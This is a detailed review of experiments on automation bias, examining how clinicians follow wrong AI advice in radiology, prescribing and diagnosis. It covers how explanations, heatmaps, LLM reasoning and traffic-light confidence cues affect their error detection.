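Experience made a large difference in a study of radiology residents. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 invented breast-imaging reports. One version gave an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the findings, and the other gave an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each of the 20 residents saw one version of every case. Every case appeared with both a right and a wrong estimate, so the results cannot be due to planting the errors in harder cases.

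| | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: correct management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: correct management | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents: median confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents: median confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 5 | 1 |

The confidence ratings reflect error detection more closely than rejection rates do. Advanced residents usually recognised when an estimate was wrong. Early-stage residents were only slightly less confident in wrong estimates than in right ones, so their main problem was probably failing to notice errors rather than reluctance to overrule the AI.

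The most dangerous errors were falsely low risk estimates for cancers. Early-stage residents chose the correct management for 92% of cancers when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong.

Residents in their fourth and fifth years lost almost nothing to wrong estimates, while radiologists with more than 15 years' experience lost 37 points in the mammogram experiment. This is odd, but the materials probably explain much of it. The residents read descriptions of the findings, so someone else had already interpreted the image. A resident who knows how a suspicious lesion is described can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to decide what the lesion is, and the AI's suggestion can influence that decision.

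The study also cannot separate the effects of general seniority and specific training, because all the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each group had ten residents, so a few unusual people could have affected the result.

A comparison with unaided readings also suggests that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly flagged harmless variations, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

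Experience did not always protect clinicians from following wrong advice. Seniority made no significant difference to how often intensive care physicians stopped unsafe doses. In Taib's mammography experiment, experienced specialists found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they read with the AI than when they read without it. Experts may cope better with false marks, because these show them where to look.

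### How plausible the error is

The same error can be obvious to one clinician and plausible to another, as the two groups of residents show. Whether the error is easy to check also matters, as the older evidence on electrocardiograms (ECGs) helps illustrate.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. If both percentages refer to the same set of cases, about two in five of the accepted errors led to unnecessary treatment.

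A quarter is low compared with the mammogram experiment, even though nobody had set up the ECG errors to be noticed. An ECG label is probably easier to check, because the tracing is usually on the same page and a trained reader can check it in seconds for the irregular beats that define atrial fibrillation. A radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category has to judge the whole mammogram again.

The errors in the Pakistan trial were meant to be harder to notice. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as "subtle yet clinically significant" but says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. By the rough calculation above, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. Even the very experienced radiologists did worse with wrong suggestions, but this does not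 mean that subtle errors are easier to catch, because the physicians could use other references, about 30% of them did not consult ChatGPT, and choosing the right diagnosis is a different task from choosing an exact category on a scale.

These comparisons are rough because the experiments differ in many ways. A direct test would be to give some clinicians obviously wrong advice on a case and others subtly wrong advice on the same case.

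### Judging first

Wrong advice seems to reduce clinicians' accuracy less when they have already committed to an answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray examinations and then saw the AI's answer and a heatmap. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. For students, the fall was 9.6 points and the rise was 13.0.

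The 4.8-point figure, unlike the gap in the mammogram experiment, measures the harm from wrong advice alone, because each participant's first answer provides the baseline. At these rates, the AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 74% of examinations (13.4 / 18.2), or 58% for students. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but students did slightly worse overall on examinations that showed disease, where a mistake may matter most.

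Nobody in the comparison saw the AI's answer first, so a small loss does not prove that judging first helped. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment that compared the two orders. Clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

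People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still not reconsider the evidence when it disagrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They gave several reasons for changing a category, in roughly equal proportions, including that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Accuracy scores don't measure this drawback of judging first, because a resident can become more confident in a wrong answer without changing it.

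### Time pressure

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and limited time among the factors that make automation bias more likely. This is plausible, since checking takes time that a hurried clinician needs for other work, but the experiments with planted errors provide little direct evidence for it. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, but every group had the same amount of time.

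In the Madrid consultations, the assistant appeared to improve accuracy less when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and because it measured overall accuracy, tired doctors may have either followed more bad suggestions or ignored more good ones. Another reason to doubt that tired doctors follow more wrong advice is that interruptions did not increase automation bias errors in the earlier prescribing experiment. But being interrupted during a simulation may be much less stressful than having a waiting room full of patients.

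### Why frequent errors may exaggerate vigilance

Most of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than anyone would accept from a diagnostic product.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | How obvious the errors were |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 right | A wrong category, which the radiologist had to judge from the image |
| Trial in Pakistan | 3 of 6, in one group | Subtle, but meant to be identifiable by a trained doctor |
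| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half | Risk 33 to 80 points off; obvious to most advanced residents |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 with the assistant visible | Natural errors in difficult cases, which doctors often made themselves |

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which is why Jeremy Wolfe wanted tests of mammography AI to include fewer cancers. Clinicians also have to find wrong recommendations, so they should miss a larger share of those when they are rare.

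Signal detection theory shows why. Suppose that a share p of recommendations are wrong, and that following a wrong one does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A clinician who wants to minimise the total harm should reject a recommendation when the expected harm of following it exceeds the expected harm of rejecting it. If impressions follow two normal curves with equal spread, the best threshold is:

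c = ln[(1 − p) / (pk)] / d′

As errors become rarer, p falls and c rises, so the clinician should require stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation. The table uses d′ = 1.5, the same value as at the bedside, and k = 3 as an illustration.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% | 49% |
| 1 in 3 | 85% | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 7% |
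| 1 in 100 | 6% | 0.1% |

The second row closely matches the intensive care physicians' results when one recommendation in three was unsafe (83% and 29%). If one recommendation in 100 were wrong, physicians with the same ability to recognise errors would catch only 6% of them. A higher k raises that figure, but even if following a wrong recommendation were 30 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, physicians using the best threshold would catch only about 48%.

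Real clinicians probably adjust much less than this. They don't know the error rate, and many would keep checking out of habit or professional duty. They can also react only to errors they notice. The advanced residents had very little confidence in the wrong estimates, so they must have realised that the AI was unreliable, which may have kept them alert for the remaining cases. The inexperienced radiologists could barely tell wrong suggestions from right ones, so frequent errors gave them little warning. High error rates in experiments therefore probably make clinicians seem more vigilant than they are in practice, especially when the errors are obvious. The very low detection rate among inexperienced radiologists may have more to do with how hard the task was.

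Researchers could test this by comparing readings of the same cases in and out of the laboratory. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used this design in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* to study how a high proportion of cancers affects radiologists' readings. They gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. The researchers also had the original radiologist's assessment of each mammogram from routine screening.

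Lower vigilance may be acceptable when a system is usually right. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, 105,934 women in Sweden had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, so the extra cancers they found with AI outnumbered any they missed by trusting it when it was wrong.

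Some systems in use aren't usually right, though. Sánchez also recounts an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Such a system gives wrong advice more often than the planted-error experiments do. Clinicians who got used to ignoring its alerts would probably also dismiss some of the few that were right.

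## Experiments that compare wrong advice with and without an explanation

Clinicians often followed wrong advice in the planted-error experiments. An explanation might have helped them notice more of the errors or persuaded them to accept more. To find out which, researchers have to give clinicians wrong advice both with and without an explanation. Few studies have done this, and some of those studies combine the results for right and wrong advice.

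### The design that the question needs

A full test needs the six conditions that Nagendran and colleagues recommended after their bedside simulation: right or wrong advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Another group given no advice would show how well clinicians do alone.

If clinicians follow wrong advice less often when it comes with a good explanation than when it comes with none, the explanation helped them catch errors. If good and poor explanations have the same effect, clinicians are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The conditions with right advice show whether clinicians have become better at telling right advice from wrong or just more inclined to accept or reject all advice.

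It is unclear what makes an explanation of wrong advice good. An explanation that shows a dose was based on a mistyped blood pressure helps by exposing the error, but a fluent argument for the same dose might seem better to the reader. Poor explanations are easier to make. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the patient's features and their supposed contributions to the insulin dose without telling the clinicians.

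Overall accuracy also can't show whether an explanation helps clinicians detect wrong recommendations, because it can rise while they catch fewer errors. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a persuasive explanation makes clinicians agree with it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They gain four correct answers on the 80 right recommendations and lose at most one on the 20 wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points.

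Two experiments with clinicians report separate results for wrong advice with and without an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed hospital clinicians heatmaps from deliberately biased models. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave prescribers several kinds of explanation for an antidepressant recommendation. A third experiment comes close to reporting this comparison. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists a language model's diagnoses, including its natural errors.

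Other experiments answer only part of the question. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) included some wrong advice, but its main result combines wrong and right advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used only right advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used recommended doses that nobody had labelled right or wrong.

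| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Advice shown both with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | Standard and biased |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 antidepressant prescribers | Patient features, prescribing rules or a placebo | Right and wrong |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning or a ranked list | Right and wrong, but the plain version often included a short reason |
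| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | Right and wrong, combined in the main result |
| Gaube and colleagues | 222 physicians | Marks on the X-ray | Right only |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors | Five patient features | Not labelled |

### Heatmaps

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether an explanation can reveal a faulty model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who worked across 13 states according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. They read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, along with an AI's ratings of whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts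 of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that level, in percentage points.

| AI model | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the experiment, Malcom and Smith describe a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps should have exposed this bias, because they highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia. A clinician who realised that the model was responding to bone would have had good reason to ignore its rating.

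Yet accuracy was only about 2 points higher with the heatmaps, which is a fifth of the loss. Malcom and Smith say the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the decline. Jabbour told them that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. This may be hard with a chest X-ray because the ribs lie over the lungs, so a clinician who sees colour over a rib might assume the model has found something in the lung behind it. Cinà and colleagues' kidney example has the same ambiguity.

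A biased model is sometimes right, since some patients over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. If the biased cases included such patients, clinicians must have lost more than 11 points on the cases where the model was wrong. The effect of heatmaps on those cases alone could also differ from 2 points.

#### A more favourable result

People who say that explanations help often have evidence like Senoner's experiment in mind. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with an AI score, and some radiologists also had a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesion images and the share of normal images judged correctly, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap added, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3).

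Radiologists may have achieved this gain without catching more of the AI's errors. Only seven of the 50 images showed a lesion, so finding one more lesion raises a radiologist's balanced accuracy by about 7 points. Based on the published accuracy figures, the AI detected five of the seven lesions and correctly cleared 40 of the 43 normal images, so it was wrong on just five images. If two in three radiologists each found one more lesion that the AI had correctly flagged, that would explain the whole gain.

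Radiologists with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI alone (82.2%), so at least some of them must have corrected some of its errors. But radiologists without heatmaps may have corrected just as many and scored lower because they rejected more of its correct results. The results for the five images the AI got wrong would show whether this happened.

Heatmaps do not always improve overall accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight papers, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

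### Reasons for choosing a drug

Jacobs and colleagues tested three versions of an explanation in words, which avoids the ambiguity of a coloured patch. Their participants, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each participant made five choices without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was wrong four times. The researchers labelled every recommendation as coming from a different AI model, so that participants would not form a view of how reliable "the AI" was.

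One explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Another gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The third was a placebo, which said only that recommendations "are based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (codes hospitals use to record diagnoses).

Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The table shows the average score of the drugs that participants chose. Without any recommendation, the average was 0.357.

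| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent over-reliance, and stress that participants did significantly worse with a wrong recommendation and a list of features than with no recommendation. That comparison combines the effects of the wrong recommendation and the explanation. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between the score with the feature list, 0.262, and the score for wrong recommendations without an explanation, 0.298. Based on the published confidence intervals, the list could have lowered the score by as much as 0.10 or raised it by 0.03. The experiment therefore does not show that listing features made over-reliance worse, but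 there is also no sign that the list helped.

When the recommendation was wrong, the score was highest with the prescribing rules, but it was only 0.03 higher than with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The rules are also the closest to a verifiable explanation, because a prescriber can compare them with the patient's history. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, a condition that makes the drug less suitable. A rule that mentioned this would have exposed the error, while a list of influential features might not have.

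Participants often ignored the recommendations, so explanations had less opportunity to change their choices. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose a drug that matched the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. The score is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because a participant can reject a poor drug and then choose another poor one.

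Participants rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), which is some evidence that they noticed something was wrong. But they were about as confident in their final choice after a wrong recommendation as after a right one, and none of the explanations significantly changed that.

### When the advice is right or unlabelled

When all the advice is correct, explanations can improve accuracy without making anyone more critical of the advice. Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians a correct diagnosis for each chest X-ray, sometimes with marks showing where the problem was. With the marks, accuracy was 5.7% higher among physicians in internal and emergency medicine and 3.4% higher among radiologists, though the difference for radiologists was not statistically significant. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help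 radiologists considerably too.

The marks may have helped physicians see the abnormality for themselves, or they may have made the advice more convincing. When all the advice is right, either effect improves accuracy. But if the AI marked a healthy patch of lung and called it pneumonia, a physician who used the mark to examine the lung could see that the diagnosis was wrong, while one who found the mark convincing would be more likely to accept it.

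The same difficulty affects research on which explanation format works best. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) with radiologists reading X-rays. Explanations based on features of the individual case made the radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI's recommendations than explanations based on typical examples did. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. Being more receptive helps when the AI is right but could lead to more mistakes when it is wrong.

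Kraft and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which eight professionals marked brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings. When they used the AI to review completed scoring, a version with explanations and confidence scores improved their performance by about 30% more than an opaque version. But the researchers judged performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI more closely. This experiment therefore also doesn't show whether the professionals checked the AI's output better or just agreed with it more.

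#### Doses without a right answer

In a 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues measured how much explanations changed the doses that intensive care doctors prescribed. The doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressors for patients described on a laptop, with or without the AI Clinician's recommendations. Some recommendations came with an explanation that listed the five most important features.

| Average difference from doses chosen without advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and features |
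|---|---|---|
| Fluid (ml/h) | 90 | 85 |
| Vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The recommendation significantly changed the doses doctors chose, but the explanation had little further effect. This could be because the explanation gave no reason why the dose suited the patient's group. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each. The explanation listed the features on which the patient was most typical of their group, which could help a doctor judge whether the system had put the patient in the right one.

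Several doctors commented that the features did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the recommendations more closely. Perhaps the doctors noticed that the explanations were weak and disregarded them. Since nobody had labelled the doses, it is impossible to say whether disregarding the explanations improved or worsened their decisions.

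### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Spitzer and colleagues claim that physicians improved because seeing a language model's reasoning helps them identify and correct its errors. This is one of the strongest claims made for explanations, but their own figures mostly point to a different reason for the improvement.

Radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw diagnoses from GPT-4, already an old model when the experiment took place in late 2025, in one of three formats:

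- The standard output gave one diagnosis, with a short reason or none.
- The ranked list gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each.
- The step-by-step reasoning gave one diagnosis and explained how the findings led to it.

Compared with the group without AI, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the standard output, 2.5 points higher with the ranked list and 12.2 points higher with the reasoning. Only the last difference was statistically significant (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher in the reasoning group than in the standard group (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

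If the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, they should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often they gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, counting only the first diagnosis in the ranked list.

| GPT-4's output | Standard | Ranked list | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
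| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. Reasoning looks better only when compared with the ranked list. This is evidence that the list is a poor format, but not that detailed reasoning helps radiologists catch errors they would otherwise miss.

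#### Where the improvement came from

GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the standard output. Because every radiologist answered all 20 cases, the percentages can only correspond to certain whole numbers of answers. Working backwards gives these counts:

| | Standard output | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, radiologist agreed | 320 (66.7%) | 340 (73.9%) |
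| AI right, radiologist disagreed | 40 (8.3%) | 28 (6.1%) |
| AI wrong, radiologist agreed | 34 (7.1%) | 28 (6.1%) |
| AI wrong, radiologist disagreed | 86 (17.9%) | 64 (13.9%) |
| All answers | 480 | 460 |

The first row contains radiologists' correct answers when the AI was also correct. The two groups differ by 7.2 points in this row, which accounts for the entire published difference in accuracy. Radiologists' correct answers when the AI was wrong must therefore have made up about the same share of the total in both groups.

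The reasoning group did better mainly because the AI gave it more right diagnoses and because it accepted a larger share of them (92% against 89%). It had four wrong diagnoses to overcome instead of five, so it may have reached the correct answer slightly more often when the AI was wrong. But it rejected slightly fewer of the wrong diagnoses, 70% compared with 72% in the standard group.

The two groups were similarly good at telling wrong diagnoses from right ones, with a d′ of about 1.8 for the standard output and 1.9 for the reasoning. Neither figure is precise, because there were so few wrong diagnoses. If every answer is treated as independent, the effect of the reasoning on how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis could be anywhere from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 15.

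The experiment also compared longer explanations with shorter ones, not with none. The standard outputs averaged 63 words and the step-by-step versions 189. In a case that Spitzer and colleagues reproduce, a woman had a mass in a blind eye and signs of cancer in her liver and bones. The standard output suggested melanoma of the eye based on these findings, and the step-by-step version gave the same findings in more detail. If a few lines of reasoning are enough for a radiologist to spot a mistake, this experiment would underestimate the benefit of explanations.

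#### The analyses that adjust for correctness

The AI's accuracy differed between formats, and the researchers tried to account for this in two ways. One was a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. After this adjustment, the reasoning group still had about 1.7 times the standard group's odds of a correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5).

This result could occur even if the reasoning had no effect on error detection. The model estimates one overall advantage for each format, so a greater willingness to accept right diagnoses could produce that advantage. The adjustment for explanations may also have inflated the reasoning group's result. Working backwards in the same way shows that eight of this group's 16 right diagnoses came with an incorrect explanation, compared with two of 15 in the standard group. Radiologists in the reasoning group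 accepted those diagnoses anyway, and the model could attribute that to the format.

The other analysis kept only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with reasoning. Reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made a larger difference.

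The analysis probably also leaves out all the wrong diagnoses. The percentages correspond to eight cases (for example, 149 correct answers out of 192 without AI). If GPT-4 had been wrong on even one of the eight, the ranked-list group would have been very unlikely to reach 95.8%, given how often it followed wrong diagnoses. The analysis therefore suggests that the format makes little difference when the AI is right, but it provides almost no evidence about catching errors.

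#### Why the ranked list did badly

When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. The eye case fits this account, because its list contained metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and two inflammatory conditions, but not the correct diagnosis, melanoma.

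The errors may also have differed between formats. GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases with the list, compared with four or five in the other formats. Some of the extra errors may have been near misses that radiologists would have made themselves, as "metastatic carcinoma" might be for a melanoma that has spread. In three of the seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Researchers could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the errors by writing the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

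### Whether clinicians respond to the content

An explanation can help clinicians catch errors only if they respond to its content. In an experiment by Shafti and colleagues (2022) with non-clinicians, poor explanations made advice as influential as good ones did, so participants apparently did not respond to the content. Nagendran and colleagues report that Shafti's team thought the presence of an explanation might have reassured people because the AI was performing well.

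The placebo in the antidepressant experiment tested this idea with clinicians. If an empty explanation reassured them, they should have chosen better drugs when the recommendation was right and worse ones when it was wrong. Instead, their scores were slightly lower when it was right and slightly higher when it was wrong. This is some evidence against a strong effect from the mere presence of an explanation, although the placebo, a sentence about diagnosis codes, may have had too little content for anyone to take it as an explanation.

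Longer explanations may be more persuasive. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was incorrect and 90.8% if it was correct. Incorrect reasoning should have made them more hesitant if they were examining it critically. With the standard output and the ranked list, they followed right diagnoses less often when the explanation was incorrect. The correct and incorrect explanations came from different cases, so some of these differences may reflect how easy the cases were, and a radiologist who is already sure of the diagnosis has little reason to object to a flaw in the argument for it.

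In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, when dermatologists agreed with the AI's diagnosis, they trusted the AI slightly more if its reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.087). The correlation disappeared when it was calculated with trust ratings from a phase in which the dermatologists had not seen the AI's reasons, so they were probably reading the reasons when they had them. But a clinician who trusts familiar reasons could still accept a wrong diagnosis that comes with them.

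Explanations seem more useful when clinicians can compare their content with other information. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far cancer has spread, radiologists said that one explanation format let them verify individual lesions and spot the AI's errors there, but did not let them evaluate how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. When this format exposed a mistake, they became less confident in the AI. They most trusted a different format that followed clinical reasoning more closely.

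An explanation that exposes errors should sometimes reduce trust, which is a reason not to choose explanations by how much clinicians trust them. Such an explanation would fail in a study that counts only increased trust as success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging.

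### Results for wrong advice

The table gives the results for wrong or biased advice and the results from Han's evidence-card experiment. The intervals are rough and treat answers or groups as independent. None of the experiments clearly shows that an explanation reduced over-reliance, but most are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

Results were slightly favourable for the evidence card and the prescribing rules, which gave clinicians something to compare with the image or the patient, and unfavourable for the list of features, which described the model's calculation. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but it could also be due to chance.

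| Experiment and explanation | Measure when advice was wrong | Without explanation | With explanation | Apparent effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues: heatmap | Change in accuracy from working alone | −11.3 points | −9.1 points | 2.2 points better; clinicians did not recover |
| Jacobs and colleagues: placebo | Score of chosen drug, 0 to 1 | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.01 better (0.06 worse to 0.08 better) |
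| Jacobs and colleagues: patient features | Score of chosen drug, 0 to 1 | 0.298 | 0.262 | 0.04 worse (0.10 worse to 0.03 better) |
| Jacobs and colleagues: prescribing rules | Score of chosen drug, 0 to 1 | 0.298 | 0.327 | 0.03 better (0.04 worse to 0.10 better) |
| Spitzer and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning | Followed the wrong diagnosis | 28% (standard output) | 30% | 2 points worse (15 worse to 10 better) |
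| Spitzer and colleagues: ranked list | Followed the wrong first diagnosis | 28% (standard output) | 63% to 80% | Much worse, but on a different set of errors |
| Han and colleagues: evidence card | Followed the wrong recommendation | 49% | 43% | 5 points better (5 worse to 16 better) |

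## Trials of other ways to prompt checking

An explanation leaves clinicians to decide whether a recommendation needs checking. Other measures influence that decision more directly, for example by marking doubtful recommendations or withholding the advice until clinicians have made their own judgement. Any such measure could also make clinicians reject more correct recommendations, which may cancel the benefit if the system is usually right.

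### A traffic light for each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning light on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

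The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's 2025 trial, the same proportion of planted errors lowered scores by 14 points compared with unaltered advice. The cues may therefore have offset about half of the drop in scores from such errors, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of physicians.

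The light's colour depends on the average of three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation, according to the trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title. The models are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| Average confidence | Light | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests | Red | Tells the physician to examine the recommendation critically |
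| At or above that accuracy, but below 100% | Orange | Discourages complacency |
| 100% | Green | Signals full agreement, with the usual safety warnings still on screen |

Only two of the three raters are independent of ChatGPT-5.1, because GPT-5.1 is the model behind it.

The threshold for red also means that, with the same ratings, a less accurate chatbot would get fewer red lights, although its users have more reason to be careful. Suppose the three models' confidence ratings are 100%, 100% and 60%, an average of 87%. The light is red if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90% but orange if it is 80%.

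#### When the models share an error

Because the light flags recommendations that may be wrong, a physician who rejects one with a red light may have checked it against the case or may just have followed the light. Researchers could tell which by showing a red light beside some correct recommendations and a green light beside some wrong ones. Physicians who were checking would often overrule these misleading lights.

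This kind of warning probably works better on planted errors than on ChatGPT's own mistakes. A model that could have solved the case has a good chance of detecting an error that researchers inserted. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the feature of the case that misled it may also mislead the other models, and GPT-5.1 may simply approve its own reasoning.

In an invented example, physicians catch 50% of wrong recommendations without a light. With the light, they catch 90% of the errors it marks red but only 25% of the rest, because they find the absence of a red light reassuring. If it marks 80% of errors, they catch 77% overall. If the models share so many errors that it marks only 20%, they catch 38%, fewer than without the light. The light has to mark more than about 38% of errors to help.

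A green light on wrong advice would be the most dangerous result, because the confidence of three models would give the physician a reason not to look further. One of Matsumoto's radiologists apparently took the lack of marks on a radiograph as a similar reason.

#### Whether physicians rejected more right advice

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they do not show whether the cues made physicians reject more correct recommendations. For example, physicians could have gained 20 points on the three altered cases and lost 5 on the other three. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same gains and losses would lower the average score by 2.5 points. The score is also an indirect measure of error detection, because it covers the alternative diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

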